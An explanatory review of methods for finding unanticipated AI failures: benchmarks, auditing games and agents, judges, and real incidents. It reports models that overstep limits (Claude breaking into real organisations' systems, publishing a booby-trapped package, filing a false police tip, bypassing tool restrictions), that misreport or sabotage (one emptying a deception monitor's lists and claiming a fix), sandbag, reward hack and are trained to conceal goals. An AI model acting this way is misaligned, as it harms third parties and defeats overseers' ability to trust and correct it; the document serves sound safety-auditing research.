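Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative when the tests were more realistic. The transcripts suggested that some had missed the opportunity to act because it now came later in the conversation and among mundane material, so the drop may not reflect better behaviour. A team that makes its tests more realistic may therefore need to run more of them, and should check whether the target noticed the opportunity before counting a pass.

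Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes an add-on of the same name that goes further by testing coding agents such as Claude Code inside the software that ordinarily runs them, with their real instructions and tools. The auditor still invents most of the tools' results, and an implausible result can reveal that the agent is being tested. Williams and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from real conversations.

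### What existing benchmarks miss

An agent that passes a safety benchmark may still be unsafe in situations the benchmark left out. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeAudit, a tool to estimate how much benchmarks miss. It tests agents that use tools such as email and online shopping. In most of its scenarios, the user is not an attacker, and the harm comes from the agent mishandling an ordinary or ambiguous request.

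SafeAudit works in two steps. A language model first lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and ways each could go wrong. For example, the agent might find two people with the same name and silently choose one, pay an outdated account number, or fail to check that a payment went through. The model then turns these patterns into specific requests from different people, such as a charity treasurer paying out grants or a finance chief running a payroll. In some requests, the user tells the agent not to ask for confirmation. Each set is fixed at 500 cases, with 20 in each of 25 subcategories.

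To decide what a benchmark already covers, the researchers have a model write a short safety rule for each benchmark case, specific enough to prevent the failure in that case. They reduce these rules to a small set, which they add to the agent's instructions. If the agent still behaves unsafely in a SafeAudit case, they count that case as uncovered. This applies Li and colleagues' rule about fixes.

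The table compares SafeAudit with two other generators, each given the same budget. One simply asked a model for unsafe scenarios, and the other, SIRAJ, worked from eight categories of risk. The values are the average share of uncovered cases over 12 environments from three benchmarks.

| Model running the agent | Simple request | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 23% | 30% | 45% |
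| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 17% | 19% |

SafeAudit found the most uncovered cases in 31 of the 36 comparisons. Its rates of uncovered cases ranged from 5.6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku searching the web to 78.0% for GPT-4o mini using utility tools. The researchers tested stronger models in five environments, where the rates were 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B.

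This is fairly good evidence that the benchmarks have gaps and that thinking through the agent's work step by step finds more of them than asking for dangerous scenarios. But an uncovered case may not be a new kind of failure, because an agent can disobey a rule that covers the situation. The same benchmark therefore looks more complete when the agent is better at applying rules, which Chen and colleagues give as one reason for GPT-5's low figures. Their main judge was also wrong in about 8.5% of cases in an earlier evaluation, so some of GPT-5's uncovered cases may be false alarms.

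The percentages are shares of cases, and one weakness can produce many cases. A single subcategory that always fails adds four percentage points. SafeAudit could still have been finding new weaknesses when the share of uncovered cases levelled off as the researchers ran more tests. If half the cases always fail, the share stays at 50% however many new weaknesses the search finds.

A separate check comes closer to counting kinds of failure. A model described each remaining failure by its mechanism, the step where it occurred and the scenario, then compared it with the benchmark's cases. In most environments, more than half the failures were new by this standard. In one case, the agent replied to the right email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different, possibly malicious email. The standard is generous, though, because a failure with an old mechanism at a familiar step counts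 as new if the scenario is new.

SafeAudit might well have found a double refund, since it covers whether an agent checks that a payment went through. It would have been less likely to find the railway's version, because it varies the user's job and way of delegating but isn't instructed to vary the language.

### Trained and prompted search

*Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measures how much training improves a searcher. Its system, AuditDM, looks for mistakes by models that answer questions about pictures. An auditor model writes difficult questions and uses image software to alter the pictures. It receives a reward when the target model's answer differs in meaning from the consensus answer from a group of other models.

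The trained auditor and an untrained version each made 20,000 attempts to find errors in PaliGemma2-3B, a small model. The untrained auditor, which relied on its instructions alone, found a genuine error in 21.4% of attempts, compared with 91.1% for the trained one. Two stronger models checked the answers, and people settled their disagreements. The trained auditor therefore found roughly 18,200 errors and the untrained one 4,300, so training is worthwhile for a team that wants many examples.

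The comparison doesn't show that training finds more kinds of error. The reward has no term for variety, so the auditor could have learned a few reliable tricks, as Perez's generator did with invisibility. Starting from thousands of different pictures probably prevented the worst repetition. Counting the distinct errors each auditor found, and ideally the attempts each needed, would settle this.

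AuditDM has an advantage in finding unanticipated failures, however, because disagreement between models can reveal an error that nobody has described. The system found more than 20 categories of failure and named them only afterwards. In some, such as counting and recognising colours, a model with 28 billion parameters did worse than the one with 3 billion, which few people would have expected. But disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models share, so it may be a poor guide to safety if they all learned the same unsafe behaviour.

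### Telling a new kind from a new example

A team needs to count distinct failures to tell whether a search has found new kinds, because success rates can't show this. The 18,444 offensive replies in the 2022 experiment, for example, could have come from a handful of weaknesses or from thousands.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that talks to a customer-service agent and maps the steps it follows, such as looking up a booking, checking whether the customer can cancel it and asking for confirmation. The tool then writes a test for each place on the map. One test might press the agent to cancel a booking it has just refused to cancel. A separate program with access to the agent's source code works out which tests target the same check, so that duplicates don't count.

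Across four agents, the tests written with the map covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks per agent. Tests that a model wrote from the same conversations without the map covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. The improvement is modest, but the map comes from the agent's behaviour, so it can include a check that no tester had listed. It can't include steps that the early conversations never reached, and the tests target only checks that the agent skips or gets wrong.

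A more direct experiment would hide a known kind of failure from the search. For example, a team could remove fraud from Rainbow Teaming's grid, delete every mention of it from the instructions to the generator and judge, and see how often the search still found it. Bloom's test with planted quirks doesn't measure this, because Bloom received a description of each quirk. A method that rarely finds failures hidden this way is unlikely to do better at finding ones its developers never anticipated.

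People still seem to define most of the new categories. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks can measure only "preexisting notions of harm", and that Microsoft's red team often has to work out what a new ability makes possible. When language models became more persuasive, the team considered how a scammer might use one. It then built an automated scam caller by connecting a model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. A program that only writes prompts could not have built that system. Once people had identified the danger, they could write tests for it and automate much of the repetition.

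## Deep investigation by auditing agents

AI safety researchers use auditing games to test whether investigators can find a problem without being told what to look for. One team trains a model to have a strange or harmful habit, and a second team investigates the model without knowing what the habit is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can measure how often investigators succeed, which is impossible for failures that are still unknown.

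Most investigators in these games spend a long time on a single model and use each result to decide what to try next.

### Games between people

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to conceal this goal under questioning. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the goal. That is a good result, but the experiment was small, with only four teams and one model. It is also hard to repeat, because a team that has heard the answer can't play again.

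Later researchers added innocent models to catch investigators who accuse too readily. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities by doing badly on tests. The red team prepared two models that did this and three that did not. It also gave models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

After 160 hours of work, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging, largely because the distracting habits looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. Training exposed the sandbagging model they had missed, since a single worked example restored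 its scores. But it sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of investigators is too few to estimate how well these methods work in general.

### Anthropic's three agents

AI agents can repeat an auditing game as often as researchers like, because they start each run with no memory of the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three such agents.

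The investigator agent chats with the target, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. In one run, the agent used these tools to find signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. On the game from Marks and colleagues, the investigator succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. One of its main weaknesses was fixating on an early guess.

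Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If runs are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, four runs have a 43% chance of including at least one success, and ten have a 75% chance. Pooling therefore did about as well as four independent runs would if someone could always recognise a right answer among them. If Anthropic pooled many more than four, either the runs tended to make the same mistakes or the right answer was sometimes missed when the findings were combined.

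The second agent searches broadly, holding hundreds of conversations with the target in parallel. In Anthropic's test, it uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. It did so by producing many possibly worrying transcripts for a person to review, which left some of the hardest work to the reviewer.

The 42% for depth comes from one difficult secret and the 70% for breadth comes from ten different behaviours, so these figures do not show that breadth beat depth. *When AI Snitches*, a blog post by the software company Maxim AI, says the investigator also identified seven out of ten. If so, the two agents tied, although ten models are too few to reveal a modest difference.

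The third agent, like Bloom, builds a test for a behaviour that somebody specifies. Its tests distinguished altered models from ordinary ones in 88% of runs.

Anthropic warns that it developed its agents partly on the same game it used to test them, so the results on that game may be unrepresentative. The agents also had more trouble than people do keeping track of a long investigation.

### Evidence lost in the average

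In January 2026, Anthropic tested whether a broad search could detect sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They didn't train these models to hide the sabotage. They added two harmless versions and ran Petri on all five, with about 700 seeds producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

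The researcher classified all five correctly and was more than 97% sure about the three saboteurs. The automated reports alone would have exposed only one of them.

The evidence for the other two was already in the transcripts. Petri's judge had nearly always flagged sabotage when it scored individual conversations, but the flags disappeared when the software averaged the scores and wrote an overall summary. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, too close to 2 to stand out. All five models, including the harmless ones, also misbehaved erratically in other ways, which made the averages even less informative.

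The researcher got round this by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored highest for bizarre behaviour. In one incriminating transcript, a model had to repair a monitor that checked AI output for deception but kept crashing. The model emptied the monitor's lists of things to look for, then reported that it had fixed it.

It makes sense for a broad search to produce candidates and for a person to investigate a few of them properly. But the saboteurs were not hiding, which is probably why one researcher did better in two hours than Taylor's investigators did in 240. The researcher still missed some evidence during the game. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteurs continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

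### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a much larger set of games. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It covers 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Each behaviour appears in four models, one for every combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The researchers planted the behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI that has it. The weaker training against confession used examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger training also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

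The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It is instructed to keep several guesses open and to test each by changing one thing at a time. For example, if the target praises a researcher from Anthropic, the agent might repeat the conversation with a researcher from another company. After writing 25,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), it must reduce its findings to at most ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The full experiment has 11,648 runs, with 16 for each pairing of a model with one of 13 sets of tools.

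AuditBench's limit of ten guesses is generous. A run can succeed even if nine are wrong, and every target has a planted behaviour, so the agent isn't penalised for false alarms. The benchmark therefore measures whether the agent's guesses include the right answer. A company deciding whether to release a model would also need to know which guesses to believe.

### Varied prompts helped most

The agent could always hold ordinary conversations with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. Three of these tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling makes the target's reply begin with words the agent chooses. User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives the target a piece of plain text to continue, outside any conversation.

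The agent could use these one prompt at a time or in batch versions, in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the replies.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
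| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three tools made almost no difference when the agent had to think of each prompt itself, but they raised success by at least 16 percentage points when another model supplied many different prompts. The agent therefore improved most when it was given more breadth. However, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the variety of prompts, because an agent with a batch tool could also read far more of the target's output. The 25,000-token limit didn't count what the tools returned.

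One planted behaviour shows why varied prompts help. The target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. In ordinary conversation, the agent has no reason to say it works at Anthropic, so it rarely sees anything odd. When the target wrote the user's messages, it produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training had included many of them. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with the weaker training against confession.

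Tools that examine the target's internal activity can also give the agent an idea it was missing. When one target model was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found this scepticism by chatting in only one of 16 runs. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics raised this to eight, because some of the topics concerned regulation. A second tool, a model trained to describe the activity in words, raised it to 14. The agent would need about 32 independent runs of ordinary chat to have the same chance of finding the behaviour as in a single run with the second tool. Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate, but changing the method clearly helped much more here than repeating it a few times would have.

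But across all the models, no internal tool matched the batch tools. On the models trained more strongly not to confess, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

### When more evidence makes an agent worse

Petri's transcripts lowered the success rate, which seems odd because they supplemented ordinary chat. For each target, Petri ran 106 seeds three times and provided the 50 conversations with the most worrying or bizarre behaviour.

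The average combines very different results for different behaviours. When the planted behaviour was deferring to users even when they are wrong, the agent found it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts and 17 of 64 without them. When it was withholding information from users who might harm animals, the agent found it in 37 runs with the transcripts and 60 without them.

A team could therefore benefit from using both methods. If the runs are independent and these rates hold for every model, two ordinary runs have a 46% chance of finding the deference, while one run of each kind has a 74% chance. One run of each kind would still find the behaviour about animals 97% of the time.

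The transcripts did harm by changing what the agents did next. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as the others. Half of them used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself, which the others almost never considered. Most of Petri's standard seeds involve opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours relate to it. The agents had adopted the assumptions of the people who wrote the seeds, much as Siddique fears engineers will adopt those in an AI's list of hazards.

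Sheshadri and colleagues call the wider problem a gap between tool and agent, because a tool can reveal good evidence that the agent then fails to use. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the agent never tried it. Tools can also mislead agents. Altering a target's activity to make it more honest often led the target to admit to faults it didn't have, and agents wasted time on them.

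The agent can also read the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model had a planted tendency to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. An internal tool pointed to the format of competition problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Coming up with a good guess is much harder than checking one, and more evidence doesn't always make it easier.

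A more capable agent might use its tools better. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the experiment, so these success rates are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

### Training models not to confess

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any training against confession, the models that had learned from documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those that had learned from conversations. The stronger training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

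An auditing agent can find some behaviours even when the model won't disclose them. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond appear in ordinary replies, and the agent found them reliably just by chatting with the model. A model's failure to disclose a behaviour is a bigger obstacle when the behaviour needs a particular trigger.

The models' training greatly affected how often the agent succeeded. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On this last group, the hardest, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

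Text completion in batches, the best tool overall, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the other models. A model trained on such documents will often produce something similar when it continues plain text. A model with an accidental failure, like the railway assistant's double refund, hasn't been trained on 40,000 documents describing it, so the tool will probably be less successful at finding it.

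A model may still contain information that it doesn't reveal when questioned. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) took 14 of the AuditBench models and trained fresh copies of Llama to imitate their replies to everyday questions. The copies confessed more readily than the originals, 65% of the time compared with 22% under the most direct questioning. They seem to have learned the hidden information faster than they learned to conceal it.

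An agent that didn't know the secret and read three randomly chosen answers identified at least the right topic 78% of the time from the copies and 38% from the originals. The 65% confession rate slightly overstates how well the method works, because it uses the stage of training at which each copy confessed most. The gains were much smaller when the originals had the stronger training against confession, or when the copy was a smaller model. Still, this is a useful kind of depth, because asking the original model more questions, however many, would not have had the same effect.

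### Giving the auditor more to read

If agents fail because they lack good ideas, background information about the target might help. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Petri in October 2026. Some auditors got a real codebase to draw on when inventing scenarios, and others got transcripts of the target's performance on a benchmark for similar behaviour.

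The auditors tried to bring out three named behaviours in coding agents: obeying harmful instructions, reward hacking, and supporting a bad code change under pressure from a user. Slater and colleagues paired two auditor models with two targets and ran 20 audits for nearly every combination. Three other models scored the results from 1 to 10.

Neither resource had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or on giving in to the user. For reward hacking, the transcripts appeared to help a great deal. They raised the scores for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

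But the auditors had also received the benchmark's abstract, which explained what the transcripts were. The abstract alone produced most of the same increase. The auditors may simply have learned from it what kind of trick to try. In a second set of scenarios, which described reward hacking differently, the transcripts made no clear difference. Slater and colleagues report no convincing benefit from the transcripts.

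The codebase lowered the reward-hacking scores. For the two pairs whose scores had room to fall, the averages dropped from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a scenario poorly suited to reward hacking, or the target may cheat less when a task looks real, in which case the lower score is closer to the truth. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and a developer would want to know that before trusting either score.

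The choice of auditor affected the results about as much as the material it was given. With no extra material, Grok 4.5's average score for reward hacking was 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when another copy of Grok 4.5 was. Bloom's results depended on the choice of model in the same way. All these auditors knew which behaviour to look for, so the study measures how well they can provoke a known failure and provides little evidence of how well they can find an unknown one.

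### What planted behaviours can show

An auditing game is easier than a real search in some ways. AuditBench's instructions tell the agent that somebody has planted a behaviour, and remind it to keep looking. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so it has to decide when to give up. Some experiments give larger hints. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the auditors knew they were looking for a bias towards something, but not what the bias was towards.

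Researchers also choose behaviours that they can describe and plant, and this kind of narrow training tends to leave traces that investigators can detect, such as the target's habit of inventing users from Anthropic. Many planted behaviours also appear frequently once someone finds the trigger. The double refund is rarer even in exactly the right conversation, so an agent that thought of that conversation and tried it three times would still miss the behaviour 86% of the time.

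A game is harder in other ways. AuditBench's models were trained to keep a secret, whereas the railway assistant isn't hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues similarly say that their sandbagging models may be harder to detect than models that learn to sandbag by accident. An agent's success rate in a game is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on its success rate with unplanned failures.

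The models can also be imperfect test cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, an ordinary model. Seven passed, meaning they showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. An investigator can hardly be faulted for missing a behaviour that a model almost never shows. Sheshadri and colleagues' own checks on the larger Llama models were more reassuring, as all 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the untrained model.

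### Behaviour that nobody planted

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used another model to search 11,060 transcripts of finished investigations for any behaviour they had not planted. The search showed that some targets continued past the end of their reply and invented the user's next message. A more specific check found this in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from models with the stronger training against confession.

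The cause was a mistake in the training data. About 11% of the examples trained the model to write a user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate on a set of test prompts fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

The investigators had produced this evidence more than 2,000 times while looking for something else. Their published instructions list formatting artefacts as "definitely not the quirk", which would have given an agent a good reason to ignore the evidence. Someone found the failure by asking a broader question about the existing transcripts. This takes few resources compared with running new investigations, and any team that has kept transcripts of old tests could do the same.

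The same review flagged other odd behaviours, but each appeared in fewer than 1% of the researchers' attempts to reproduce it, so they may have been flukes.

Audits of ordinary models have also turned up behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic says its broad agent found Claude's "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards spiritual themes. In the sabotage game, one of the supposedly harmless models gave a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that 111 seeds, run on 14 leading models for the tool's first release, brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. People had written those seeds to explore risks they already had in mind, so the spiritual conversations are a better example of something unanticipated.

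Most of these discoveries came from broad searches or from rereading a large collection of transcripts. This doesn't prove that deep investigation is worse at finding surprises, because developers have run far more broad audits. A deep investigator in an auditing game also stops when its budget runs out or reports only what the game requires.

Auditing agents can also be tested on real incidents, which nobody designed to be found. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) divided an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, into four steps. It gave a Petri-based auditor a general description of the behaviour in each step, with little or no information about the original setting. The auditor then invented its own scenarios and tried to get another model, GLM 5.2, to behave the same way. The number of attempts needed varied widely between steps, which suggests that a team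 with a small budget would have seen some of these behaviours and missed others. The auditor also had the advantage of a description of what to look for, which no one had before the incident.

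## Recognising a failure when it appears

The chance that a search finds a failure is the chance that a test triggers it multiplied by the chance that the judge then recognises it. Suppose a deep search has a 50% chance of triggering a failure and its judge has a 10% chance of recognising it. That search has a 5% chance of finding the failure. A shallow search with a 10% chance of triggering it and a judge with a 90% chance of recognising it has a 9% chance. A team that pays for long agent runs and then has a model skim the final message may be wasting most of its money.

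### Crashes and compliments

Fuzzing often uses a memory-error detector to recognise failures. The detector puts a forbidden strip of memory on either side of each piece of a program's data, and stops the program if it reads or writes there. A correct program never does that, so nearly every report is a real fault. But the detector misses the many faults that don't involve forbidden memory, such as a shop's website charging the wrong price.

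Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, has no such marker. Suppose a user plans to leave a job and open a bakery, and a chatbot calls the plan brave. That may be a fair reply to someone with savings and experience, but it is a bad one if the user mentioned, forty messages earlier, being three months behind on the rent. A judge that reads only the last exchange can't tell these cases apart. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* that harm in general also depends on who asked and what they will do with the answer.

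Deception is harder still to recognise, because the judge has to know what was true and what information the model had. If a coding agent reports that all the tests passed, the judge needs the log to discover that the agent never ran them. Even then, the agent may have misread an earlier result rather than lied.

### A thousand flags for nine failures

Serious failures are usually rare, which makes them hard to identify even with a good judge. Suppose a team has 100,000 transcripts, ten of which contain a real failure. Its judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and 1% of good transcripts (its false-alarm rate).

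The judge flags nine of the ten failures and about 1,000 of the 99,990 good transcripts, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real failures. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work. A team that checks only 100 flags, chosen at random, has a 61% chance of seeing at least one real failure.

The table compares this judge with three others on the same transcripts.

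| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags | Real failures flagged | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 9 | 168 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 10 | 168 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 18 hours |
| 50% | 0.01% | 15 | 5 | 2.5 hours |

Perfect sensitivity would let the team find one more failure but save no time, whereas cutting false alarms to a tenth would save 150 hours. The judge in the last row finds only five of the ten failures, but it raises few enough flags that somebody will read them. Those five are plenty if all ten failures are of the same kind, but if each is of a different kind, the team misses half of what it was looking for.

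A second judge can check the first one's flags. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 18 flags remain, eight of them real. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a user who is writing a crime novel. If the second judge repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain.

Doubling the number of transcripts doubles the number of false alarms to read, while the number of new kinds of failure found grows more slowly. In fuzzing, each doubling of the search found roughly the same number of new bugs. If language models behave similarly, each doubling requires twice as much reading as the last to find the same number of new failures. Fuzzing teams can manage this because nearly all their crash reports are genuine. A team looking for deception has many more false alarms to sort through, so it should probably spend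 money on a better judge before it spends more on transcripts.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company's checks before release did not stop the update.

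OpenAI had run offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tests on subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new model and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

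None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Nobody had turned that work into a test that a new model had to pass.

The remaining judges were experienced model designers at OpenAI, who spend time talking to each new model before its release. The company informally calls this a "vibe check". Some of the designers reported that this model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

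OpenAI therefore had good test results but also a vague unease. It relied on the results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The A/B tests had a particular weakness here because they measured, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training as a new reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. Testing with ten times as many users would have measured the ratings more precisely without removing any bias towards agreeable replies.

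Siding with the expert testers is easier in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every such feeling might never release anything. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and the testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. When they feel uneasy, there is then a 31% chance that the update is bad. That is too low to justify cancelling a release, but far too high to ignore. The obvious response would have been to delay for a week, have the testers work out what bothered them, and then run a few hundred conversations to see how common it was. OpenAI describes its choice as either launching the update or withholding it, which leaves out the option of investigating in depth first.

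OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully rolling back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned, in some cases, to run an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This commitment is more valuable than the sycophancy tests for catching unanticipated failures, because the first sign of one may well be an expert who senses a problem but can't explain it.

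### Break-ins that nobody had looked for

OpenAI at least had people talking to its model. When machines both run and score the tests, a serious failure can go unnoticed in the records for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The natural way to score such a test is to check whether the model got the text. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner that built the tests, the machines were online, and Claude attacked three real organisations.

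In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour.

A judge could easily have noticed the failure. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and then carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. To open an account on the registry, it tried to get an email address, then a phone number, then money to pay for the phone number.

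The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Yet once somebody asked whether Claude had reached the internet, Anthropic found them quickly, starting its review on July 23 and identifying them by the next day. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic accepts that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

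Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains a gap in the quick review. An AI agent did the searching and missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work to review them, so using a model was the only practical option.

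The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is a useful but weak check on the judge, because a scan that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. The search also covered a wide range of transcripts but a much narrower range of questions. For example, the first scan would have missed a model that did something alarming without going online.

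Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, built since then, that runs during the test and looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should catch a repeat of the failure much sooner than a review months later, but Anthropic had to know about the failure before it could build the classifier.

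### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed that it might have information about a case and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police hadn't known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators. This prevented any harm to the investigation, but it also meant the police were unlikely to complain. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

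Claude's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had banned logging in, opening an account, buying anything, typing in personal data and sending anything "destructive", but not submitting forms. On a page that asks for tips about a murder, sending a tip is an obvious example task, and a judge that checked only whether Claude had completed the form would have recorded a success. A judge with the list of banned actions might have passed it too, since a false tip isn't clearly "destructive" in the sense Anthropic probably meant.

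The tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. The new cases don't contradict its September statement, which ruled out only other cases as severe as the break-ins.

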